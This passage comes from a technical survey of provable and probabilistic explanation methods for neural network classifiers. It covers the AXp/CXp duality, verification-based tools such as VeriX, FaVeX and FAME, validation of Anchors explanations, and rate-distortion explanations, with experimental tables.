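Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on twelve tables of medical, credit, voting and similar data, with 9 to 32 features each. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units and were at least 92% accurate. The authors compared CPLEX, a mixed integer linear programming (MILP) solver, with Yices2, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. MILP solvers handle linear inequalities with some whole-number variables, while SMT solvers check whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. Each run had 30 minutes on a laptop to explain every row of a table. The results below are averages per prediction with CPLEX.

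| Dataset (features) | Subset-minimal: size | Time (s) | Minimum-size: size | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (9) | 5.15 | 0.20 | 4.86 | 0.41 |
| Cleve (13) | 8.62 | 0.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
| Voting (16) | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| Hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| Backache (32) | 19.28 | 0.85 | not finished | – |

CPLEX found subset-minimal explanations faster than Yices2 on ten of the twelve datasets. These explanations kept 60.5% of the features on average, and for some inputs every feature was needed. The search for minimum-size explanations finished on only nine datasets, where it reduced the average explanation size from 58% of the features to 53%, a modest gain for the extra time.

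The size of an explanation can depend on the classifier as well as the input. For one Republican's voting record, an earlier logic-based method had given a smallest explanation of nine votes for a Bayesian classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks and found explanations of three to five votes for the same record. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better. The result could also mean that these networks ignore most of the votes, which would not make them better classifiers.

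The MNIST experiments used networks with 15 or 20 hidden units, trained to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. CPLEX took 53 seconds on average to find a subset-minimal explanation, or about 0.07 seconds per pixel. The SMT solvers produced no explanation within an hour, and neither kind of solver finished a minimum-size search in that time. The explanations kept 64% of the 784 pixels on average. When the algorithm freed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it kept mainly the bottom of the image, because it could no longer free the pixels it reached last. Freeing pixels far from the centre first, or dark pixels first, gave explanations that looked more sensible but were no more correct.

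Marques-Silva answers doubts about scale by noting that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice, and that solvers for propositional logic routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. This is a fair reply for many kinds of classifier, but doubts remain for image networks, since each explanation took close to a minute even for the tiny MNIST networks above.

### Duality with contrastive explanations

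Each set of pixels on the algorithm's list can change the label, so it contains a contrastive explanation (CXp). In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove the duality mentioned in the first section, that the abductive explanations (AXps) of a prediction are the minimal hitting sets of its CXps and vice versa. They derive it from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theorem about diagnosing faulty systems, but there is also a short direct argument. If the kept pixels miss some CXp entirely, all pixels of that CXp are free and the label can change. Conversely, if the kept pixels are not sufficient, the free pixels can change the label, so they contain a CXp that the kept pixels miss.

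In the example, the CXps are {1} and {2,3,4}. A hitting set needs pixel 1 and at least one of the other three, so the minimal hitting sets are the AXps {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of these three AXps are {1} and {2,3,4}.

The duality also lets one find a minimum-size explanation by collecting all the CXps and computing their smallest hitting set. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this is often more efficient than searching for such an explanation directly.

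It also lets researchers list every explanation of a prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues did so for boosted trees, classifiers that add the scores of many small decision trees. On a table of German credit applicants, a prediction had 59 AXps and 67 CXps on average, and listing them took 17 seconds. On a table of loans, there were about two of each. A credit applicant who receives a single AXp may therefore see only one of dozens of equally valid explanations.

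Every AXp shares at least one feature with every CXp, so a pixel that forms a CXp by itself belongs to every AXp. In one experiment, a boosted-tree classifier separated genuine MNIST digits from digits produced by a generative network. For a genuine 6, changing a single pixel near the edge of the image could change the classifier's answer. Every AXp for that 6 therefore contains edge pixels that are not part of the digit. These pixels reveal a flaw in the training data, in which generated images sometimes had grey pixels near the edge and genuine digits rarely did.

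### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label. The size of the smallest CXp is the smallest number of pixels an attacker has to change. For the four-pixel image this is one, because {1} is a CXp. A change to only a few pixels may still be easy to see, because each pixel may change from black to white.

In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had already proved a related duality that covers the whole input space instead of a single input. They consider minimal sets of feature values that force a label on any input containing them, and minimal sets that force a different label. Any set of the first kind and any set of the second must give different values to at least one feature. Otherwise, some input would contain both sets and have to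 receive two labels. Copying the values from the label-changing set closest to a given image into that image produces an adversarial example.

They demonstrated this on an MNIST image of a 5, with a network that distinguishes 5 from 6. Only a patch of 20 pixels could vary, and each pixel was either black or white. Keeping any single pixel of the patch black guaranteed the label 5, so there were 20 explanations of one pixel each. The network classified the image as 6 only when the whole patch was white, which made that version an adversarial example. The explanations were this small only because the rest of the image stayed fixed.

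### Exact checks of Anchors

A solver can also test explanations from another method. Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for short rules that nearly always determine the prediction. For a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, a rule might be "white and male". The method draws samples that match the rule and estimates its precision, the share of matching inputs that receive the same label.

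Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, encoded boosted trees as constraints and used a solver to search for counterexamples to such rules. In a small example, a classifier labelled a pit viper "reptile", and Anchors explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also has none of these, yet the classifier labelled it "amphibian". For each rule with a counterexample, Ignatiev et al. ran the deletion algorithm on the full input, trying to free the features outside the rule first to keep as much of the rule as possible. They also shortened correct rules that contained unnecessary features.

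| Dataset (features) | Anchors rules with a counterexample | Mean rule length | Mean length after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (12) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending (9) | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (15) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (11) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit (21) | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

On four of the five datasets, most rules failed for at least one possible input. The rules were short largely because they left out features that mattered. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports a similar result for neural networks, where at most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and from another sampling method, SIS, were sufficient.

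A single counterexample does not refute an Anchors explanation, though, because the explanation is only supposed to have high precision. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues therefore checked the precision in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They wrote small neural networks with weights of −1 and 1 as logical formulas and used a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. The precision is the number of inputs that match the explanation and have the right label, divided by the number of all matching inputs. Anchors' own estimates averaged about 0.99. The precision from counting differed from this by an average of 0.13 for lending, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.34 for adult income, which puts the precision for adult income at around 0.65.

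The choice of distribution may explain part of the difference. The count gives every combination of feature values the same weight, including combinations that no real person has. If Anchors draws samples that resemble the data, the two figures measure precision under different distributions. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gap fell to 0.20 for adult income, but only from 0.25 to 0.21 for recidivism.

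### Backgrounds that never occur

A related objection is that the strict definition covers every combination of pixel values, and almost all of these look like static. An explanation may therefore have to include hundreds of pixels just to rule out images that nobody will ever show to the classifier.

Some counterexamples are ordinary inputs, however, such as the toad, which was in the dataset. An attacker can also create unusual inputs on purpose, and a proof that covers them is then useful. A large explanation may then accurately reflect that the classifier's label is easy to change.

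Where some inputs really are impossible, one can tell the solver so. Marques-Silva lists such input constraints among the main research topics in formal explainability. If K describes the possible inputs, S is sufficient when

C_S ∧ F ∧ K ∧ ¬E has no solution.

Suppose we know that the four-pixel images never contain exactly one white pixel. The counterexample 1000 is then impossible, so pixel 1 alone is sufficient and the explanation shrinks from two pixels to one. The deletion algorithm works as before. But the proof now depends on K, and if someone presents the image 1000, the explanation {1} gives the wrong answer.

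*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) applies this idea to tables, using extracted knowledge about which feature values go together. This knowledge ruled out some of the counterexamples, so more than 60% of the Anchors explanations were correct in most of the tests. Most of the correct explanations still contained features that the solver could remove. The results support part of the objection, since some of the failures under the strict definition came from impossible inputs, but many of the explanations were still wrong.

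K is much harder to write down for photographs. A formula can state that a person has only one marital status, but nobody has a formula that separates photographs from static. Narodytska and colleagues acknowledge that images may not fit their assumption that valid inputs can be described in logic. Researchers who explain image classifiers therefore usually restrict the fills in other ways. Some prove sufficiency only for small changes to the original pixels, and others give each fill a probability and accept that a few fills change the label.

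## Proved explanations for larger image networks

Researchers have since proved explanations for much larger image networks, partly by proving a weaker claim. A background pixel may no longer take any value, but only values within a distance ε of its original one. A set S of pixels is then sufficient if

c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ with x′_i = x_i for i in S and |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all other pixels i.

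This is the "robust" version of sufficiency from the first section. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so ε = 0.01 lets a pixel's value change by about two and a half steps. The distance limit is an example of the input constraint K from the previous section, and it is far easier to write down than a formula for what photographs look like.

The four-pixel classifier shows how the explanation depends on ε. It outputs 1 when 3·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 4, and we now also allow grey values between 0 and 1. On the input 1111, the left side is 6. If all four pixels may darken by up to ε, it can fall to 6 − 6ε. For ε ≤ 1/3 this is still at least 4, so the explanation is empty. With pixel 1 fixed, the left side can only fall to 6 − 3ε, so pixel 1 alone is sufficient up to ε = 2/3. For larger ε, the smallest explanation has two pixels, as it does under the strict reading, which corresponds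 to ε = 1.

Explanations also grow with ε in trained networks. In an MNIST experiment in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the average size rose from 59 pixels at ε = 0.007 to 219 at ε = 0.012. An explanation's size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing ε.

### Verification queries and VeriX

A neural network verifier is a program that proves a property of a network for every input in a region or finds an input that violates it. To test S, one asks the verifier:

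Is there an x′ in the region and a label j ≠ c(x) with f_j(x′) ≥ f_c(x)(x′)?

Here f_j is the network's score for label j, and f_c(x) is its score for the original label. If the answer is no, S is sufficient. If it is yes, the verifier returns x′ as a counterexample.

This question is easier to answer for a small region. In the previous section, every ReLU needed a switch for whether its weighted sum was positive. In a small region, many of these sums keep the same sign throughout, so their switches are fixed. Many verifiers handle the remaining ReLUs by branch and bound. They compute a lower bound on the gap between the original label's score and the highest other score. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise they pick a ReLU whose switch is not fixed, split the problem into a case where it is active and one where it is not, and bound each case separately. The number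 of cases can grow exponentially, so verifiers usually have a time limit and may stop without an answer.

VeriX, which Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett introduced in 2023, combines such queries with the deletion algorithm. It first tries to free the pixels that affect the output least. On MNIST, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* obtained explanations averaging 153 pixels with such a sensitivity order and 231 when it went through the pixels in sequence. A later version, VeriX+, tests batches of pixels and halves a batch when the proof fails. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), these methods could prove subset-minimality only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, they still returned sufficient sets, but these might contain unnecessary pixels.

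### Merging neurons

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation each query needs by running it on a smaller network. The method first bounds every neuron's output over the allowed region. It then removes neurons that behave alike over that region and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything they could have contributed. For example, it can remove sigmoid units (whose outputs lie between 0 and 1) that all stay close to 1. Suppose two such units have outputs between 0.97 and 1 and enter the next layer with weights 2 and −1. Their joint contribution lies between 2 · 0.97 − 1 = 0.94 and 2 · 1 − 0.97 = 1.03, so the interval [0.94, 1.03] can replace both.

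For each label, the smaller network outputs an interval that always contains the original network's score. If the bottom of the original label's interval is at or above the top of every other interval, no allowed input can give another label a higher score. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original one.

The proof can fail even when the fixed features are sufficient, because the intervals may be too wide. In a toy example with three features and a simplified way of merging, fixing the third feature gives [17, 59] for the predicted label and [4, 28] for its rival. These intervals overlap, so the proof fails, although the third feature is sufficient. Separating one of the three merged neurons shrinks the intervals to [37, 55] and [8, 22], and the proof succeeds.

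The full algorithm repeats this refinement. It starts with a network of 10% of the original neurons and tries to free one pixel at a time. When a proof fails, it runs the counterexample through the original network. If the label changes there too, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. If the label doesn't change, the counterexample came from the merging, and the algorithm adds back another 10% of the neurons and tries again. In the worst case it ends up with the original network. The final explanation is therefore subset-minimal, and it is the same one the deletion algorithm would find on the original network if it tried the pixels in the same order.

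The MNIST network had seven layers of 200 sigmoid units. The other two networks classified CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and each had two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The table gives averages. The explanation sizes come from runs with time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively.

| Dataset (pixels) | ε | Time without merging (s) | Time with merging (s) | Size at time limit, without | Size at time limit, with |
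|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784) | 0.01 | 208 | 122 | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024) | 0.001 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB (1,024) | 0.01 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 | 231 |

Merging produces smaller explanations only because it lets the algorithm get further before time runs out. Even with merging, explaining one traffic sign image took almost three hours. For CIFAR-10, the paper chose a small ε because the network was not very robust. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this ε is only about a quarter of the step between neighbouring colour values. No other image that an 8-bit file can store lies within that distance, so the proof covers only values in between.

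The largest speed-up was on a network that guides a taxiing aircraft by camera. The method took 36 seconds per explanation, compared with 8,815 seconds reported in the earlier VeriX paper. Different machines and verifiers may account for part of the gap.

### Larger batches and unanswered queries

De Palma and colleagues leave the network unchanged and reduce the work between queries. Their algorithm, FaVeX, first tries to free all pixels at once and halves the batch whenever the proof fails. A successful proof covers the case where all pixels in the batch vary together with those already free, so FaVeX can free the whole batch. Once the proof fails for a single pixel, FaVeX tests the remaining pixels one by one, because further large batches are unlikely to succeed.

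Consecutive queries differ by only one or a few pixels, so FaVeX can also reuse work from the previous query. It can start a new branch-and-bound search with the case distinctions from the last one. It also looks for counterexamples near the input that came closest to changing the label in the previous query, varying only the newly freed pixels. On a CIFAR-10 network with 100 ReLUs and ε = 2/255, testing pixels one by one took 468 seconds per image, halving batches took 198, and FaVeX took 14. Each method kept 204 pixels on average.

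Even with the speed-up, some queries end without an answer. Methods usually keep the pixel in that case, which is safe but may make the explanation larger than necessary. De Palma and colleagues found that, on their larger networks, every pixel in the explanation was kept for this reason. The verifier found no counterexamples in up to seven hours per image, so there was no evidence that any particular pixel was needed.

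They therefore define "verifier-optimal" explanations, which distinguish kept pixels that have a counterexample from those for which the verifier gave no answer. The algorithm lets the latter vary in all later queries, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. The table compares the two definitions on CIFAR-10 networks with about 24,600 and 230,000 ReLUs, with a limit of 60 seconds per query.

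| Dataset, layers | ε | Standard: pixels kept | Time (s) | Verifier-optimal: pixels kept | With counterexample | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 | 0.25 | 248 | 2,690 | 255 | 160 | 613 |
| MNIST, 7 | 0.25 | 452 | 14,318 | 457 | 207 | 4,447 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 8/255 | 461 | 8,984 | 462 | 210 | 1,151 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 | 16/255 | 731 | 25,487 | 733 | 467 | 6,533 |

The proof still applies to all kept pixels together, because a query that succeeds while the unanswered pixels vary also succeeds when they are fixed. But the pixels with a counterexample are not proved to be sufficient by themselves. They are not proved to be necessary either, because the counterexample may depend on changes to the unanswered pixels, which the explanation holds fixed. In De Palma and colleagues' introductory example, for instance, the standard method frees feature 8, but the new one lists it among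 the features with a counterexample.

These are by far the largest networks in this section, but the averages for the seven-layer networks come from only three images each. The convolutional networks were also trained in a way that makes small changes easier to verify. A network of the same size without this training might leave many more queries unanswered.

### Freeing many pixels with one set of bounds

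Checking pixels separately and then freeing all that pass is unsound. On the input 1111, the four-pixel classifier keeps its output if pixel 2, 3 or 4 alone turns black, but not if all three do. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by giving each pixel a penalty that can be added to those of other pixels.

They use CROWN, a method that encloses a network's scores between linear functions of the input. For each rival label i, this gives an upper bound on its lead over the original label. Let b_i be the value of this bound on the original image, which is negative if the original label is safely ahead. Let c_ij be the most that pixel j can add to the bound by moving within its range. A batch A of pixels can be freed if

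b_i + Σ_{j in A} c_ij ≤ 0 for every rival label i.

The bound holds for every combination of changes in the region, so the sum accounts for pixels that cannot change the prediction separately but can together. For the four-pixel classifier with ε = 1, b_i is −2. Freeing pixel 1 adds 3 to the sum and freeing any other pixel adds 1, so we can again free two of the other three pixels.

Choosing the largest batch is a knapsack problem with one budget per rival label. With only two labels, sorting the pixels by how much of the budget each uses solves it. With more labels, the problem is NP-hard, so FAME repeatedly picks the pixel that uses up the smallest share of its tightest budget. In a single round, this left on average fewer than nine pixels more than the exact solution did, and it was 9 to 12 times faster.

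Linear bounds become looser as the region grows. FAME therefore computes them first for inputs in which at most m pixels change, frees a batch of up to m pixels, and repeats the calculation with those pixels free and up to m others changing. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels individually. The result is minimal only relative to the bounds, because CROWN's bounds cannot prove that another pixel can be freed, but an exact verifier might. For true subset-minimality, a second phase uses adversarial attacks to find pixels that must stay and passes the undecided ones to VeriX+ with an exact verifier, Marabou.

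The experiments ran on a laptop processor, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and ε = 0.01 for GTSRB. Each table cell gives the average number of pixels and the time.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, first phase | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (13.9 s) | 225 (8.8 s) | 224 (13.7 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (56.7 s) | 122 (5.6 s) | 114 (33.8 s) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 (56.2 s) | 333 (5.3 s) | 333 (9.3 s) |
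| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 (185.0 s) | 322 (7.4 s) | 322 (138.1 s) |

On three of the four networks, the first phase gave smaller sets than VeriX+. VeriX+ guarantees subset-minimality, but a subset-minimal set need not be the smallest possible, and the two methods free pixels in different orders. The fully connected GTSRB network is an exception to Boumazouza and colleagues' description of FAME's explanations as consistently smaller. On that network, a single round of batch freeing left only 243 pixels, fewer than the repeated rounds left.

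On average, the attacks left 44 pixels undecided on the fully connected MNIST network, and the exact verifier freed fewer than one of them. The linear bounds had already found nearly all the pixels that could be freed. Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on a small residual network for CIFAR-10, but they note that the bounds become less precise in deeper networks.

### Additive models and minimum size

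None of these methods guarantees minimum size, which is out of reach for general networks. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that it becomes feasible if the architecture keeps the features apart. A neural additive model computes

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + f_n(x_n),

where β is a constant and each f_i is a small network that receives only one feature. With two labels, the sign of f(x) decides the prediction.

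Suppose the score is positive, and let Δ_i be the largest drop in f_i when feature i moves by at most ε. The features outside S can jointly lower the score by the sum of their drops, so S is sufficient exactly when this sum is at most f(x). As with the linear classifiers in the previous section, freeing the features with the smallest drops first gives the smallest explanation. If the score is 5 and the drops are 1, 2, 2 and 4, one can free the first three features and keep only the last. The deletion algorithm might free the last feature first, and then it could free only the feature with drop 1 and would keep two features in the explanation.

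Computing the drops exactly takes a lot of computation, but the algorithm only needs their order. It uses a verifier to narrow an interval around each drop until the intervals no longer overlap. It can do this for all features in parallel, and each query involves only one of the small networks. A binary search through the sorted list then finds the point where the explanation stops being sufficient. For 1,000 features, the search takes about ten queries to the whole model.

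On a tabular breast cancer dataset, the explanations had 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds, while those from the deletion algorithm run in sensitivity order had 16.3 features and took 637 seconds. On a tabular dataset of home-equity loans, the explanations were again smaller, with 5.6 features instead of 9.5, but took 318 seconds instead of 250.

Additive models are of little use for images because they cannot represent whether two neighbouring pixels differ, which depends on both values together. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) therefore allow components that receive several features. They prove that finding a minimum-size explanation is then Σ2p-hard again, even if each component receives at most a fixed number of features.

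When two components share a feature, adding the worst output of each can underestimate the lowest possible total. Suppose x₂ is free and enters two components. When x₂ is 0, they output −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they output 3 and −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so the prediction is safe. Adding the worst outputs gives −4, which would require x₂ to be 0 and 1 at once.

Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first is to accept the pessimistic sum as a stricter definition of sufficiency, so that an integer program can find a smallest set that meets it. This set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a smaller one may be too. The second is to restrict the model to few interactions with limited overlap, which lets their method find a true minimum. Convolutional networks satisfy neither restriction because their layers repeatedly combine overlapping groups of pixels.

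### Small-change proofs and noise tests

A proof for small changes doesn't imply a good result in a test with random noise, or vice versa. For example, the empty set is provably sufficient for the four-pixel classifier at ε = 0.3, but if we randomly set each of the four pixels to black or white, the output stays 1 in only 7 of 16 cases.

A set of kept pixels can pass most noise tests even when a small change to the background would change the label. For example, a linear classifier might receive an image with 10,000 grey background pixels of value 0.5, half with weight 1 and half with weight −1, so their contributions cancel. The label changes if their weighted sum falls below −90. If we replace each pixel with a random value between 0 and 1, the sum has a standard deviation of about 29, and the label changes roughly once in 1,100 draws. But moving every background pixel by only 0.01 in the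 direction that lowers the sum reduces it by 100 and changes the label.

Experiments support this. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, only 3% of the sampling-based Anchors explanations for CIFAR-10 passed verification, even though ε was tiny. Bassan and colleagues replaced each of their verification queries with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The explanations became smaller and took only seconds to compute, but just 31% were provably sufficient on a credit dataset and 25% on the home-equity dataset, because the samples had missed some of the functions' low points.

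Conversely, a small-change proof covers almost none of the backgrounds in a noise test. Even at ε = 0.25, the largest value in the experiments above, a uniformly random pixel has at most a 1/2 chance of being within ε of its original value. De Palma and colleagues' explanations for the seven-layer MNIST network left about 327 pixels free, so the chance that a random background lies within the proved region is below 10⁻⁹⁸.

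In one traffic-sign example, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* concludes that the sign's interior is irrelevant to the prediction because the explanation omits it. The proof shows only that changing the omitted pixels by up to 0.01 each does not change the prediction. The interior is still clearly visible in every image the proof covers, and the network may well rely on it. Painting a different symbol there could change the label without contradicting the proof.

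A proof over the whole input domain, like those in the previous section, covers uniform noise between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise can fall outside this range, so one has to clip it or prove the claim for a larger range.

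## Rate-distortion explanations and the expected effect of random backgrounds

A proof holds for every background in a region, but larger regions require the explanation to keep more pixels. Macdonald and colleagues instead give each background a probability and measure how much the classifier's score changes on average. They count a set of pixels as relevant if the score stays nearly constant when random content replaces the others.

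The idea comes from the theory of lossy compression, in which a shorter message is less accurate. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021) illustrate it with an example in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*. Alice has a photograph that a network classifies as a monkey, and she can send Bob only a limited number of its pixels. Bob fills in the rest of the image with random values and runs the same network. Alice's best choice is to send the pixels that mattered most for the label "monkey".

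### The trade-off between size and distortion

The number of kept pixels is the rate. The cost of keeping so few is the expected distortion D(S) from the first section, which is half the average squared change in score under random fills. The rate-distortion function gives the smallest number of pixels that keeps the distortion within a limit ε:

R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }.

For the four-pixel image from the first section, R(ε) is 0 when the distortion limit ε is at least 9/32, because the empty set is then enough. It is 1 when ε is at least 1/16 but less than 9/32, where pixel 1 is enough, and 2 when ε is less than 1/16.

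If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, D(S) is half the probability that the label changes, so S is δ-relevant exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2.

With graded scores, a low distortion still limits how often the label changes. Suppose Φ(x) is a softmax score above 1/2. As in the bound for the robustness loss, the label can change only if this score falls to 1/2 or lower, a drop of at least Φ(x) − 1/2. Markov's inequality then gives

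Pr[label changes] ≤ 2·D(S) / (Φ(x) − 1/2)².

For a score of 0.9 and a distortion of 0.002, at most 2.5% of the fills change the label.

The bound does not hold for pre-softmax scores, which Macdonald and colleagues use in their experiments. Suppose the score for "dog" is 10 on the photograph and on every composite image, while the score for "cat" rises from 4 on the photograph to 12 on the composites. The distortion is then zero, but the predicted label changes from "dog" to "cat" on every composite.

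### Why no fast method can guarantee a small set

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k pixels exists is NP^PP-complete for every δ in [1/2, 1). The NP part is the search for a good set among exponentially many candidates, and the PP part is checking a single candidate, which requires knowing what share of all fills preserves the label. With 100 black-or-white background pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ fills. The case δ = 1 is different because a single fill that changes the label is enough to reject the set.

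Their proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, a standard NP^PP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether the first k variables of a logical formula can be set so that more than half of the settings of the other variables make the formula true. An explanation method can only keep pixels or randomise them, so the proof gives each of the first k variables two pixels, one black and one white in the image. Keeping the black pixel sets the variable to 0, and keeping the white one sets it to 1. When a random fill gives the two pixels of any variable different values, another random pixel decides the output. Those fills split evenly between the two labels, so only fills in which every pair matches can produce a majority.

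Checking a candidate set is easy if we can tolerate slight imprecision. Suppose we only need to distinguish sets that keep the label with probability at least δ from sets that keep it with probability below δ − γ. We can draw n random fills and accept the set if the label stays the same in at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value, bounds the probability of a wrong decision by e^(−nγ²/2). For γ = 0.05, about 3,700 fills bring this below 1%.

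The search stays hard even with this tolerance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set at most d^(1−α) times as large as the smallest one, where d is the number of pixels and α is any constant above 0. Keeping the whole image already guarantees a factor of d, so hardly any useful guarantee is possible. For 784 pixels and α = 0.1, the excluded factor would be about 400. The theorem concerns the worst case as images grow, so it does not rule out good results on a particular trained network.

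### The reduction from satisfiability

The proof shows that an algorithm with such a guarantee could solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any setting of its variables makes a formula true. Let φ be a formula with t variables. The proof builds a classifier that represents each variable by q pixels and has M further pixels v:

Φ′ = φ(a₁, …, a_t) OR (v₁ AND … AND v_M), where a_i = u_i1 AND … AND u_iq.

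The image to explain is entirely white. The second half of the classifier is then true, so the output is 1 whatever φ is.

Suppose some setting makes φ true. We keep all q pixels of every variable that is 1 in this setting and randomise everything else. The variables we kept stay at 1. Each of the others becomes 0 unless all q of its pixels come out white, which has probability 2^(−q). If q is large enough, φ is evaluated on this setting with probability at least δ, so at most t·q pixels suffice.

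If no setting makes φ true, the output can be 1 only when all M of the v pixels are white. Randomising any of them lowers the probability that the output is 1 to 1/2 or less, so for δ = 0.9 every δ-relevant set must contain all of them.

With ten variables and δ = 0.9, q = 7 is enough, so a satisfiable formula needs at most 70 pixels. If M is 10,000, an unsatisfiable formula needs at least 10,000 pixels. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of 100 of the minimum would return at most 7,000 pixels in the first case and at least 10,000 in the second, which would reveal whether φ is satisfiable. Since M can be much larger than t·q, the same argument rules out every factor of the form d^(1−α).

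Image classifiers are not trained to encode logical puzzles, so a heuristic may do much better in practice. But *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites a proof that the same limit applies to decision trees as well as neural networks, even though people usually consider decision trees easy to interpret.

### Gradient descent on a soft mask

Macdonald and colleagues call their heuristic Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE). It replaces the set S with a mask s whose values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to minimise

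D(s) + λ‖s‖₁,

where ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the mask values and λ sets the price of keeping a pixel. Because intermediate values mix image and noise, a soft mask can have a low distortion that rises when someone rounds its values to 0 and 1.

The distortion splits into two parts:

D(s) = ½·(Φ(x) − E[Φ(x̃)])² + ½·Var[Φ(x̃)].

The first part, the bias, measures how far the average score on the composite images x̃ is from the original score. The second, the variance, measures how much the score varies between fills. In the first section's example with composite scores of 0.4 and 1.0, the bias is zero, so all the distortion comes from the variance.

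Computing the distortion therefore requires only the mean and variance of the score. RDE estimates them without drawing any fills, using assumed density filtering. This method passes the mean and variance of each pixel through the network layer by layer, treating the activations in each layer as Gaussian. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns a mean μ into exactly Wμ + b and a covariance matrix Σ into exactly WΣWᵀ.

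A ReLU turns a Gaussian input into something that is no longer Gaussian. If its input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its output has mean

σ·f(μ/σ) + μ·F(μ/σ),

where f is the density of the standard normal distribution and F its cumulative distribution function. A similar formula gives the variance. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The true output is exactly 0 half of the time, but the method passes on a bell curve with the same mean and variance. Such errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

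Correlations between activations are a further difficulty, and a simple variant of RDE ignores them. If two activations with variance 1 are perfectly correlated, their sum has variance 4, but this variant would compute 2. A second variant tracks an approximate covariance matrix, built from the 30 strongest patterns of variation in the training images. Both variants use Gaussian noise for the fills, with a mean and spread estimated from the training data.

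### The tests on MNIST and STL-10

Macdonald and colleagues compared RDE with seven other methods, including SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, on MNIST and on STL-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. The MNIST network was 99% accurate. For STL-10 they used VGG-16, a convolutional network, and retrained it to 93.5% accuracy. They replaced its max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each patch, with average pooling. Averaging is linear, so the exact formulas above apply to it.

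Each method ranks the pixels of an image by relevance. The test starts with a completely random image, restores the original pixels in order of rank, and measures the distortion along the way. A good ranking makes the distortion fall quickly. Macdonald and colleagues averaged the curves over 50 images from each dataset, five per class, with 512 random fills per image for MNIST and 64 for STL-10.

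On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest for RDE. For one image of a 6, RDE highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes the digit from a 0 or an 8. On STL-10, RDE had the steepest initial drop, but other methods reached a lower distortion once more of the image was restored. Macdonald and colleagues expected this because RDE is designed to find a few highly relevant pixels, not large sets. Its masks give most pixels little or no relevance, so they provide little basis for ranking those pixels.

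The test also favours RDE, since it measures nearly the same quantity that RDE minimises. SHAP instead divides the score among the pixels according to their contributions, and its top-ranked pixels need not be sufficient together. The results support the claim that RDE finds small sets with low distortion under random noise, but they are weaker evidence that it identifies what the network uses on ordinary photographs better than other methods do.

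### Exact sizes and black-box models

The penalty weight λ controls the size of an explanation only indirectly, so a user who wants exactly 50 pixels has to try several values. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta instead minimise D(s) while requiring the mask values to add up to at most k. They use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step it finds the k pixels whose inclusion would lower the distortion fastest, according to the gradient, and moves the current mask part of the way towards a mask that keeps only those pixels. An average of two masks within the size limit is also within the limit, so the algorithm never has to correct the size.

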